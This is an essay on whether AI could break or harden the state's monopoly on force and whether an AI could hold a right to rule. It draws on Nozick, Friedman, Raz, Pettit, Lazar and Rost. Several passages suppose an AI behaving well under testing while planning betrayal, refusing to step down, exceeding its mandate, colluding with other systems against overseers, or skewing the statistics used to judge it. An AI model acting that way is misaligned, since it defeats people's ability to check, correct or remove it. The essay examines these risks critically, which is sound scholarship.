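On 1 June Ukraine used cargo trucks to smuggle drones deep into Russia. Ukraine had trained the drones' software on photographs of an old Tu-95 bomber in a Ukrainian museum, so that they could recognise the aircraft and its weakest points, often the fuel tanks in the wings. The drones flew first on their own and then under human pilots, and hit bombers as far away as Siberia. On 13 June, just before starting its bombing campaign, Israel launched explosive drones from inside Iran against radars and missile sites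 it had selected with the help of AI.

Sims infers that rebels, terrorists and even ordinary people will be able to strike in this way. A government that cannot protect its people from such attacks gives them less reason to obey it. He expects weak states to lose control of large areas. Companies backed by a major power might then keep order there, as chartered companies once did, or warlords with drones and local support might.

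Sims expects the monopoly to disappear in some countries but harden in strong states. The Catholic Church lost much of Europe in the Reformation but became more centralised in what remained, and he thinks the states of Europe, North America and parts of East Asia, along with Russia, could do the same. They would replace officials with AI, scan private communications and keep a file on everyone inside their borders. He says it will be accurate to call this a technological police state.

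States carried out both attacks, which weakens this argument. The drones were cheap, but Ukraine's security service spent about a year and a half preparing its operation, and Israel had spies in Iran and an air force ready to follow up. A small group would have to find the targets, get the weapons past border guards and keep the plan secret for months. AI may make some of that easier, but the June attacks do not show that it already has.

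Syria is a better test because the attackers there were rebels. The Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used its own drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Its leaders took over the ministries and within two months announced that all armed factions would dissolve into a new national army. Some factions resisted, but the winners clearly wanted the monopoly for themselves. The Houthis in Yemen, whom Sims mentions as a force American air strikes could not defeat, also tax people and run courts in the territory they hold.

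Groups that only want to destroy things do not necessarily break the state's monopoly. If saboteurs burn down a power station and go into hiding, the government has failed to prevent a crime, but Weber's definition doesn't require a state to prevent all crime. The monopoly starts to break when residents stop calling the police and pay somebody else to protect them from drones.

### Hammond's default future

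Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, gave an earlier version of this forecast in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He asks readers to imagine that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. People could get used to having no privacy, build thicker walls, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. Hammond thinks AI is hardly different from the glasses and puts liberal democracy on a "knife edge" between an all-seeing state and a collapsing one.

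Hammond's explanation relies on transaction costs, the effort of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist, and Hammond applies the idea to governments. Cities regulated taxis because passengers could not check every driver. Once phone apps made checking easy, Hammond says, taxis' share of hired rides in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years, and ride-sharing platforms took over much of the regulator's work.

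He then projects how this would unfold in the United States if its government barely adapts. In the early 2030s AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, and disputes move to private AI judges that can review all the evidence in an afternoon. Later, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and link their cameras to recognise known burglars. After 2040 many cities turn themselves into company towns with checkpoints, and people who cannot afford private security rarely leave these towns except to travel to another secure zone. Other countries become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, fail altogether, or stay open by rebuilding their governments around AI.

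Private providers would have a legal advantage in such a world. The US Constitution protects a defendant from having to testify against himself, but it does not stop a gated community from demanding a face scan at the entrance. Hammond points to airports, where travellers already accept searches they would resent on the street.

But the taxi example is a poor guide to what would happen to the state's monopoly on force. Uber replaced a licensing office but never gained the power to arrest anyone, so a driver attacked by a passenger still calls the police. Most of the services on Hammond's list, such as tutoring, health care and product safety, are not part of Weber's definition of the state. Private arbitration comes closer, but today a winner who cannot collect goes to a state court. The federal government could lose nearly all of these functions and still hold the monopoly until a company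 town refused to let federal agents in.

The series also contains a strong argument against its own forecast. Hammond gave up his teenage anarchism when he concluded that a patchwork of small, voluntary jurisdictions would not last. Stronger neighbours would conquer some, and the others would merge to defend themselves, as Europe's principalities did. Only dramatic technological change could prevent this. He thinks AI might be such a change, but in his own timeline, strong states use AI to conquer failed ones.

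Hammond still holds much of this view. In a more recent interview with Forethought, he discussed how falling transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government, and how AI users could overload courts and regulators with filings. He now offers Estonia's digital government as a model and the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government in an age of plenty. Neither state has given up any control over the use of force. One listener objected that the Emirates probably support the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. The Emirati government denies this. If the listener is right, a rich state is backing a private army in a weak state, which is close to what Sims predicts.

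### Protection as a product

Others have argued for breaking up the monopoly. In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of The Times, claimed that the size of governments depends on how much can be gained through violence. Cannon and mass armies had favoured big states, which could afford them. Computers would reverse this by letting the rich move their wealth into encrypted digital money that no tax collector could find. Governments would then have to compete for residents, as hotels compete for guests, by offering good protection at a low price.

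The predicted collapse in tax revenue did not follow the arrival of digital money. Taxes in the rich democracies took about a third of national income in 2000 and slightly more in 2024. Most people earn wages from an employer the government can find, and live in houses that encryption cannot hide.

The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan has the most developed plan of this kind. He defines a network state as an online community that acts together, buys land in many places and eventually wins recognition from existing governments. It would divide the world by people rather than by territory, and fund itself through members' subscriptions. In "God, State, Network", part of *The Network State*, he argues that encryption limits governments in a way that no law can. Even a government with thousands of nuclear weapons, for example, cannot spend someone's bitcoin without the private key.

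Srinivasan admits that officers could beat the key out of its owner. But first they would have to work out who the owner was and where he lived, and then do the same for everybody else. If tracing and visiting one person took 200 hours of police time at $50 an hour, doing it to a million people would cost $10 billion. He allows one real exception, a cheap army of AI police drones, which he thinks China might eventually build.

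That exception could undo the whole argument, because Srinivasan's plan depends on coercion being expensive, and it is expensive mainly because people have to do it. If software and drones cut the cost of each visit from $10,000 to $100, the same campaign would cost $100 million, which most governments could afford. The flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December suggest that AI may also weaken encryption.

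Encryption also cannot protect a person's body. If one member of a network state stabs another in a flat in Lisbon, the network can expel the attacker and freeze his account, but the Portuguese police will arrest him. Srinivasan himself lists cases in which states have won, including the American arrest of Ross Ulbricht, who ran an online drug market. In 2024 he opened a campus for his followers in Malaysia, where they live under Malaysian law.

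### What Dean Ball suggested

Dean Ball, who defended Anthropic's property rights against the Pentagon, touched on the same idea in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Hyperdimensional, May 2026). He calls the state a tragic necessity and says AI may one day perform enough of its core functions to make "new architectures of civilization" possible. The remark has attracted attention because Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI policy.

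He never lists the functions, but earlier in the same passage he credits the state with providing a stable business environment, infrastructure and national defence, and he later calls defence a key reason for having a state at all. If he means those three, AI would have to take over the army to meet his description. He also doesn't say whether AI would do the work for a government, for rival companies or on its own behalf. If it worked for a government, the state would only be delegating.

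Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* took the passage as an allusion to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world. Ball replied that he did not think a singleton was likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade society in ways nobody could have predicted.

Ball raises the possibility of competing providers, which intrigues him as a libertarian and frightens him as a conservative, but he does not argue that they would work. His essay proposes a much more modest policy, in which private institutions would stand between the government and the AI companies and reduce catastrophic risks, partly so that the government has less excuse to take all advanced AI for itself.

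### Nozick's route from a market to a state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick worked through what a market in protection would lead to. He begins with no government. People have rights to their lives and property, and each person may enforce those rights. Enforcing them alone is dangerous, so neighbours promise to help one another. But then everyone is always on call, even for neighbours who keep starting quarrels. Some people therefore set up agencies that sell protection.

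Now suppose Ann accuses Ben of stealing her car. Her agency finds him guilty, his agency finds him innocent, and neither will back down. Nozick sees three ways this can go:

- The agencies fight, and Ann's agency usually wins. Ben's fellow customers switch to it, because nobody wants to pay for protection that fails.
- Each agency wins close to its own base. Customers in the wrong area move house or change agency, and each agency ends up dominating one territory.
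- The agencies are evenly matched. They get tired of expensive battles and agree to accept the rulings of a third party, which Nozick counts as joining a single legal system.

In every case Nozick considers, almost everyone in an area comes under one system. He thinks protection differs from ordinary goods because a protector may be useless against a customer of a stronger one, whereas a car still gets its owner to work even if better cars exist.

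A few people will still insist on enforcing their own rights. Nozick argues that the dominant agency may stop them from punishing its customers by unreliable methods, because anyone may resist a procedure that carries a high risk of punishing the innocent. In practice only the dominant agency is strong enough to impose its view of which methods are reliable. This gives it a monopoly, though it protects only those who pay. Nozick calls this arrangement an ultraminimal state.

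The ban leaves the independents unable to defend themselves against the agency's customers, so the agency owes them compensation. The cheapest way to compensate them is to protect them too, at a reduced price if necessary. Once the agency protects everyone in the territory, it has become a minimal state without anybody planning it.

The steps leading to the dominant agency are a prediction, while the ban and the compensation are mostly a moral argument about what that agency may do and what it owes. The prediction matters more to whether the monopoly can break up, because a dominant agency with no scruples could skip the compensation.

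### Friedman's market with many agencies

A year before Nozick, the economist David Friedman described a market in which agencies keep competing and none gains a monopoly. His account, in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), offers an answer to Nozick's. Friedman argues that agencies are businesses, and that a battle costs far more than a stolen car is worth. Customers of a warlike agency would have to pay for its wars, so many of them would leave. Each pair of agencies would therefore agree in advance on a private court for disputes between their customers. Different pairs might choose courts with different rules, for example on whether to execute murderers.

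Nozick would say that these agencies had formed a single system, but Weber's definition gives a clearer test. If no court the agencies use can overrule all the others, nobody has the final say, and there is no state.

Friedman admits that a lot depends on the number of agencies. If two or three covered the whole United States, they could conspire to become a government. If there were 10,000 and one tried this, its customers would hire another to protect them. He guesses that the number would be nearer 10,000 than three, because police forces that serve more than a million people seem to him much too big to be efficient.

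The economist Tyler Cowen objected in 1992 that agencies able to cooperate for peace can also cooperate against newcomers. They could refuse to recognise a new agency's verdicts, drive it out and raise their prices together. Friedman replied that agencies make their agreements in pairs, so the market has no central body that could organise a boycott.

Friedman's best historical case is medieval Iceland, which had courts and a common law but no executive to enforce them. People who won lawsuits enforced the judgments themselves or sold their claims to somebody stronger. This system lasted about three centuries. By the thirteenth century, a handful of families had gained control of most of the chieftaincies, and after decades of civil war the Icelanders submitted to the king of Norway. The case shows that a society can go without a monopoly for centuries, and that Nozick's process can still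 eventually produce one.

### Which steps AI would change

AI would make Friedman's agreements far easier to reach. Ten thousand agencies would form about 50 million pairs, too many for human lawyers to handle but not for software. Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes this kind of bargaining in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that negotiates for them. If your child had asthma, your agent would charge more for driving diesel trucks down your street. A delivery truck's agent would see the price but not the reason for it, and would either pay you and your neighbours or choose another route. Ten thousand residents could form a coalition against a polluting factory almost instantly.

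However, Krier acknowledges the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. Easier negotiation helps agencies that need to negotiate, but an agency that expects to win every fight has less reason to negotiate and can break an agreement that no longer suits it.

A central body may also emerge. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, argues that outcomes will depend on whether those agents operate within one platform or across several. If all the agencies' software ran on one company's platform, that company could organise the boycott that Cowen described.

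The efficient size of an agency would probably change too. Friedman was thinking of police officers, and an agency needs about twice as many of them to protect twice as many people. But a model costs the same to train however many people it protects. Suppose that a good protective system costs $1 billion to develop and $100 a year to run for each customer. If 10,000 agencies shared the American population, each would have about 34,000 customers and would need to charge them about $29,500 each to cover its costs in the first year, while a single national agency could charge about $103.

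Small agencies would not each train their own model, but they could rent one or run an open-weight model on their own machines. If they rented, the company that owned the model might be able to decide any dispute between them by cutting off one side's access, which is the dependence Cotra worries about. Friedman's market therefore probably needs open-weight models to stay close to the best private ones, which they might not do in an intelligence explosion.

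Nozick's second case, in which rival agencies divide up the land, works only because force weakens with distance. Drones that can be launched from any parked truck make distance matter less, so agencies that could once have settled on a border would have to agree on a court or fight until one won.

His process also assumes that the winner of a fight can protect its customers afterwards. If AI made attacks cheap and defence nearly impossible, customers would gain nothing by switching to the winner, so no agency would gain a monopoly. There would hardly be a market either, because no agency would have protection worth selling. This is roughly what Sims fears for weak states. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, a small town could hold out against a large agency, and Friedman's market would look much more stable.

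AI might also weaken the moral part of the argument. Nozick lets the dominant agency forbid private justice because private justice is unreliable. Suppose a farmer who belongs to no agency could run an AI judge that made no more mistakes than the agency's own, as Hammond expects of private arbitrators. The agency could still stop him by force, but it would no longer have Nozick's reason for doing so.

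AI seems to make it easier for protection agencies to reach agreements with each other, but harder for small agencies to survive. The second effect is probably stronger, because any agency that got far enough ahead could ignore its agreements. A market in protection would then end in a monopoly sooner than in Nozick's account, and a company might hold that monopoly.

### Próspera and its prosecutor

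None of these markets can begin unless an existing state lets private providers in or is too weak to keep them out. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the most advanced attempt so far. An American company developed it with money from Peter Thiel and other Silicon Valley investors. A 2013 law allowed such zones to have their own taxes, courts and police. In Weber's terms, Honduras delegated these powers, and it later tried to take them back. Its Congress repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court found the zones unconstitutional in 2024.

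Próspera kept operating anyway. In June, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described it as consolidating its hold on its land while seeking $10.7 billion from Honduras in international arbitration. The government seemed to relent on 17 July. Pineda's *Próspera* (2026), an editorial for a Honduran radio station that opposes the zone, complained that the economic development minister had signed an agreement that day with Jorge Colindres, the zone's chief official, recognising Próspera as a go-between with foreign investors.

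In September the zone swore in its own "civil prosecutor". The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, first considered talks, according to Lopez's *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE* (2026). By 21 September he had filed a criminal complaint against Colindres and the new prosecutor for treason and usurping public functions, according to Quintero's *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera* (2026). The next day Próspera asked for a dialogue with the government, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026).

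The government had tolerated private rules and courts for two years after the ruling, and one of its ministers had just signed an agreement with the zone. But the government objected within days when the zone appointed someone with the title of prosecutor. This fits the idea that host states tolerate private regulation much more readily than private claims to enforce the law. However, this is only one case, and the prosecutor had not used force against anyone. Aspra's complaint also relied on the ruling that every appointment in the zone is void.

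Honduras did not send in the police either, and the obvious explanation is the pending arbitration, in which Próspera is claiming more than a quarter of what the country produces in a year. The arbitrators planned to visit Roatán in October to inspect the investments, and a raid just beforehand would have looked bad. Próspera's main leverage against the Honduran state is therefore a trade treaty that Honduras signed with other states. If Próspera wins and Honduras refuses to pay, the company will have to ask courts in other countries to seize Honduran property.

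## Whether an AI system could have the right to rule

Honduras's complaint against Próspera's prosecutor was about a claim of right, not an act of force. Forecasts that states, companies or AI systems will win control of force are about power, and an AI could hold all of that power without having a right to rule, meaning an actual moral entitlement to command. Public belief, which is what Weber meant by legitimacy, does not settle whether an AI has that right. Stone and Mittelstadt point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that people thought well of Enron and Volkswagen until the companies' misconduct came out.

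According to an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a right to rule may include three things: the ruler is justified in enforcing its orders, its orders create duties to obey, and its subjects owe it respect for its claim to rule. Some of these can hold without the others. If a bus driver faints and a passenger grabs the wheel, the passenger is justified in steering, and the others should probably do as they are told until the bus stops, but this doesn't give the passenger a right to drive the route tomorrow.

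### The case for obeying a wiser AI

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that an authority is legitimate when people who obey it act on the reasons they already have more successfully than they would by deciding for themselves.

Suppose a shopkeeper has to decide whether each of 100 food shipments is safe to sell. She gets 70 right on her own. An AI inspector gets 90 right, and its mistakes are independent of hers. The two will disagree about 34 shipments on average, and the inspector will be right about 27 of those. If she follows the inspector every time, she gets 90 right. If she treats its verdicts as advice and uses her own judgement whenever they disagree, she gets only 70 right. Obeying the inspector is therefore the best way for her to act on a reason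 she already had, which is to avoid selling food that would harm her customers.

The inspector in this argument could be an AI, but the argument gives it less authority than a state claims. Raz thought authority varied by person and subject, so an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's view of which drugs are safe. Likewise, a toxicologist who outperformed the AI inspector would have no duty to obey it, whereas a state claims authority over everyone in its territory. Raz also excluded matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as whom to marry. Many people would include the choice of a government.

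The old argument that the wise should rule is broader. Plato wanted philosophers to govern because they knew what was good. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and thought guardians would need to know which aims were right, know how to achieve them, and care about them more than about their own interests. He doubted that any humans could meet these demands in practice. His test case in 1985 was nuclear strategy, where citizens had in effect left decisions to experts who knew a lot about missiles but had no special insight into which cities it was right to threaten.

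*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) notes that a superintelligence might know enough to meet Dahl's demand for knowledge, so the case against guardianship could no longer rest on human ignorance. His demand for virtue is harder to meet. People can test an AI's knowledge with questions they know the answers to, but an AI that planned to betray them could behave well throughout the tests.

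Nick Bostrom's argument is based on danger rather than wisdom. In 2019 he asked what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials such as glass and metal, and suggested that some future discovery might make mass destruction that easy. If one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 800 of them. If police stopped 99% of them, eight cities would still be destroyed. To stop more, police might have to watch nearly everyone all the time, which would require AI.

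This is a strong argument for very capable enforcement, but Bostrom did not say that the enforcer would have a right to rule. In his illustration, software screens video from devices that everyone wears and passes anything suspicious to human officers, so the AI works for a government. Someone who wanted the AI in charge would also have to argue that human officers are too slow or untrustworthy. Even then, the AI would resemble the passenger who grabbed the wheel. The need to stop home-made bombs would not entitle it to set taxes or settle divorces. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, adds that a good enough end can outweigh the objections to undemocratic power only when less objectionable means could not achieve something comparable.

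### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to command. A doctor may know that your diet is killing you, but that does not give her the right to control what you eat.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2016 in *State v. Loomis*, a case about COMPAS, commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The court let judges consult the score, with warnings about its limits, but did not let it determine the sentence. Rost recounts that researchers later found COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. For Estlund, even a perfectly accurate score would not give the software or its maker the right to decide who goes to prison.

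One of Estlund's own examples suggests a good reply. After a plane crash, a flight attendant takes charge and orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, but the passenger says he does not accept her authority. Estlund thinks the passenger is still bound by it, because refusing to accept it is itself wrong in those circumstances. If an AI could prevent a catastrophe, but only if people obeyed it, refusing its authority might be wrong in the same way.

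The flight attendant's authority, however, ends when the rescuers arrive, and everyone on the plane agrees that the injured need help. Governments mostly deal with people who disagree about aims. A Catholic voter and a secular one who disagree about assisted dying will not agree on an exam that shows which AI has the better moral judgement. Estlund thinks a claim to rule has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and an AI's claim to superior wisdom would fail this test however wise the AI was.

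Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, makes a related criticism of the service conception, arguing that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. Many people accept that they should obey a law they voted against and think foolish, because it came from a procedure in which they had a say. Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, reply that whoever would produce the best results is entitled to rule. They then have to say what counts as the best results, which is one of the main things citizens disagree about.

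### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls thought political power was legitimate only if its holders could justify it with reasons accessible to all citizens. If an AI ruler reached its decisions in ways that no human could follow, it could not give such reasons.

Lazar applies this demand to computer systems. He thinks anyone who governs must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be a person or body entitled to govern. The public must also be able to check whether they meet these conditions. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 residents at random as litter constables, notifies only them, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop, but she cannot show that the town chose her. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give her authority. An AI whose mandate nobody could verify would also lack authority, even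 if all its orders were sensible.

Lazar's standard requires only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to establish whether the system as a whole stays within its limits and answers to the right people, not that every citizen understand every decision. This is difficult because companies keep their systems secret, the systems have too many parts for any one person to grasp, and the patterns a model learns may make no sense to human beings. A legislature could deal with the secrecy by requiring disclosure. In the COMPAS case, the developer kept the reasoning hidden by claiming it was a trade secret.

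A defender of AI rule could say that an AI would explain its decisions better than human governments do. Few ministers can spend an hour with one citizen, while a model could answer questions for hours, in any language and at any level of difficulty. But a convincing explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and a very capable system would be good at convincing people. Human officials also misstate their reasons, but reporters, judges and rivals often catch them, partly because they know how officials think.

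Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people lack the tools to inspect, from incomprehensible reasoning, which people could not follow even if they saw every step. Research might fix opacity, but no tool would fix incomprehensibility. A computer can check a mathematical proof that nobody has read, but there is no similar check on whether a prisoner deserved a ten-year sentence. The defender's reply therefore works best where people can judge the results for themselves, such as whether a town stayed dry after the AI redesigned its flood defences.

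### A kind ruler whom nobody can check

Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and a person is dominated when subject to a power that can interfere at will. On this view an enslaved man with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives him an order, because the master could do so at any time. An AI with the final say would dominate its subjects in the same way, even if its knowledge and motives were flawless and it never harmed any of them. Pettit also treats the justice of a state's power over its citizens as separate from the justice of citizens' relations with one another, so an AI could abolish poverty and discrimination and still hold its power unjustly.

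Lazar disagrees with Pettit's standard, arguing in a note that nobody can eliminate the possibility of interference and that it would be better to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. Your neighbours could always gang up on you, and any army could stage a coup. Suppose human police wrongly arrest one resident in 1,000 each year, and AI police would wrongly arrest one in 100,000. Anyone who cares about actual interference has a good reason to prefer the AI police.

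But the comparison leaves out what happens if the police get worse. Residents can have a human police chief removed, but nobody could remove an AI that had the final say. If such an AI had a 1% chance each year of turning permanently against its subjects, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 40%. A low rate of wrongful arrests would hardly make up for that risk. So even people who measure freedom by risk, as Lazar does, have a strong reason to want a ruler they can remove.

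### Equal treatment that people can see

Thomas Christiano argues that democratic authority rests on public equality. Institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise, for example by giving each person one vote. If an AI ruled and nobody could assess its decisions, citizens might receive equal treatment without being able to tell. Lazar goes further and argues that people who cannot know whether they receive equal treatment do not receive it.

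One unusual reply is that an AI ruler would not place any person above any other, whereas kings and party officials rank above their subjects. No one would have any say in the AI's decisions, so people would be equal in that respect, and the AI could publish statistics showing that it treated similar cases the same way.

However, the statistics would not resolve disputes about what equal treatment is. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white ones. Its maker answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both. Both can be true. Take two groups of 100 defendants, and suppose 60 in the first group and 30 in the second will reoffend:

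| | First group | Second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendants labelled high-risk | 50 | 25 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 20 (80%) |
| Reoffenders whom the software catches | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Harmless people wrongly labelled | 10 of 40 (25%) | 5 of 70 (7%) |

The software is equally reliable for both groups by two measures, yet a harmless person in the first group is more than three times as likely to get the wrong label. A predictor that made no mistakes would avoid this conflict, but even a superintelligence would make some, because whether somebody reoffends depends partly on future events, such as whether he finds a job. Somebody therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters more. Under Christiano's argument, each citizen has an equal claim to take part in that decision. If none of them has a say, they are equal only in the way that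 a dictator's subjects are.

### Could voters hand over the right to rule?

If the right to rule comes from the community's authorisation, as Lazar thinks, people could perhaps give that right to an AI in a referendum. Stone and Mittelstadt considered several ways to justify the power of automated decision systems. They found that individual consent often fails to justify this power, because people cannot understand or avoid the systems, but they were cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation.

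Lazar compares authorisation with consent. Authorisation must be informed and public, and people must be able to withdraw it. A law that gave an AI one task for five years, and let parliament end the arrangement at any time, could meet all these conditions. A vote to place an AI permanently above the constitution could not be withdrawn once it took effect. It would also bind people born afterwards, who could not amend it as they can an ordinary constitution.

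The Harvard historian Jill Lepore gives a reason to doubt whether a vote for rule by an AI would be informed. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she uses "artificial state" for the digital communications infrastructure through which governments and companies automate public discussion and end up controlling it. Simon (2026), in *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, reports that Lepore drew on Hannah Arendt's idea that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous. Lepore traces the use of computerised data in politics from the late 1950s and calls 2026 the year of the first AI election, with voters asking chatbots how to vote. If one company had built both the AI seeking power and the chatbots that advised voters, a majority for that AI would be weak evidence of informed authorisation.

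Lepore says that a handful of billionaires, including Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, steer the artificial state, and that machines are not really in charge. If she is right, it is naive to claim that an AI ruler would place nobody above anybody else, because whoever trained it and could retrain it would rank above everyone else.

Lepore's argument is less convincing as a reason to dismiss elections held today. Parties have adopted every new medium, and she accepts that using the best available tools in a campaign is not terrible in itself. She worries that politicians will extract data from machines instead of talking to constituents. She also thinks citizens can take back control, and points to growing opposition to technology companies and to proposals for a moratorium on data centres in New York.

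### Rost's six-part test

In April 2026 Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, combined several of these demands into one test. Rost applied it to a hypothetical superintelligence with limited powers, such as checking whether countries complied with a treaty. Human institutions would control everything else and could suspend or dissolve the AI's role, which would lapse unless they renewed it. Rost also assumed that the AI was sincerely trying to do its job, so none of the failures results from hostility.

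| Part of the test | What it asks | Result for a superintelligent authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimacy | Does it meet a defensible standard of rightful authority? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
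| Non-domination | Do the governed have effective ways to contest its decisions? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity fails because a successful AI would keep acquiring tasks. Legislatures would give it more work because it had done the first job well. In a crisis it might exceed its mandate, and people would approve afterwards because the result was good. Independent courts could enforce the limits, but such limits are often weak even among humans. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on collective action by workers went beyond what the Union should decide. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because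 it lacked support among governments.

Rost suggests improving resilience by using several AI systems that have different goals and check one another, which would remove the single point of failure. This would help less if the systems worked together against their overseers, much as Tyler Cowen feared that protection agencies would cooperate against newcomers.

Rost cites the Roman dictator as a precedent for corrigibility. The Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, dealt with the crisis in 16 days and resigned. If he had stayed on, other Romans could have shamed or punished him. A superintelligence would step down only if it wanted to, or if its builders had made refusal impossible, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee either.

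Rost's most useful finding is that the checks on a superintelligence could fail together. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, it still has to answer to a legislature that can replace its governors. Suppose three checks each miss an abuse one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only one time in 125, but if they all depend on the same officials understanding the same model, all three could miss it one time in five.

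### How alike minds would have to be

Rost traces these failures to political theory's unstated premise that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Rawls assumes that citizens can follow a justification, Pettit that they can recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz that they can judge an authority's record. A very capable AI might influence the statistics people use to judge it.

Part of this conclusion, that the usual checks fail when the gap in ability is "radical", is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough for those checks to work. He responds to the objection that his test is rigged by saying that existing institutions get mixed results on it. This shows that not every unelected body fails the test, but it does not show that the gap between any actual AI and its overseers would be radical.

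People also govern well-informed institutions without matching their expertise. Few citizens can follow a central bank's models, but they notice when prices rise, and legislators hire economists to question the bank's governors. A parliament could use AI systems from rival companies to examine the one that held authority. It would need some reason to trust those systems, and trusting them might be easier if they were less capable and easier to test. Rost acknowledges evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models.

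The premise also confuses differences in understanding with differences in power. North Korea's rulers dominate their subjects without being any cleverer than them. A fairly ordinary model that controlled every armed drone in a country could dominate a population that understood it perfectly. A superintelligence that only answered questions, and that people could switch off, might not dominate anyone, unless it could persuade them to do anything.

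Rawls's objection depends on the gap in understanding, while Pettit's depends mainly on the gap in power. Rost lists both among the problems that need new theory. But the old remedy of keeping weapons and money from anyone too powerful to remove may resolve much of Pettit's objection.

### Objections when the AI is a delegate

Most of these objections concern an AI with the final say. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) offers a way to tell whether an AI has that role or is only somebody's instrument. If the people who design or deploy a system effectively control it, they hold the power. If nobody effectively controls the system, and it can substantially affect others and could have acted differently, it very likely exercises power itself. He thinks chatbots already have some of this power over their users, so on his view an AI can have power of its own without ruling anyone.

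Estlund's objection has little force against an AI that acts as a delegate, because parliament remains the boss and the AI is only the expert. Pettit's objection then applies to the people who can switch the AI off, and depends on whether citizens can control them. The demands for reasons and for equal treatment remain almost unchanged. A woman who loses her benefits deserves an explanation she can challenge, whether a person or an AI made the decision. But an agency could meet these demands by publishing its rules and giving her a proper appeal. Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that power exercised through algorithms can be legitimate if it is used for the right ends, by proper procedures and with proper authority.

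Stone and Mittelstadt argue that a court's authority does not automatically extend to the company whose software it uses. When courts adopted COMPAS, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over people's liberty that voters had not given it. Lazar notes that Northpointe's chief executive could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. A legislature could remove much of this influence by choosing which kind of equality from the COMPAS dispute to require, leaving only the calculation to the company.

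### Whether force needs a human author

A person could accept AI delegates for most of government and still think that no one may let a machine sentence, arrest or kill. Pope Leo XIV took a position close to this in an address to AI scientists at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He said that machines are tools and not persons, and that certain decisions must never be delegated (Leo XIV 2026, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*). He warned that an entry on a target list or in a border control database can reduce a person to "a mere data point" (English wording from Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He also opposed legal personhood for AI because it could leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity".

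The address built on his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), rules out delegating the decision to use lethal force. A summary by the American bishops' conference, the USCCB, adds that a human being must always be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility. Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) quotes a joint warning in August from the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross that weapons which choose human targets by themselves would cross "a moral red line", and that the world was dangerously near it.

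The Pope's wording allows two readings. If certain decisions must never be delegated, a machine may not order an arrest at all. But he also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human oversight. Under that rule, a machine could order an arrest if an officer knew enough to stop the arrest in time.

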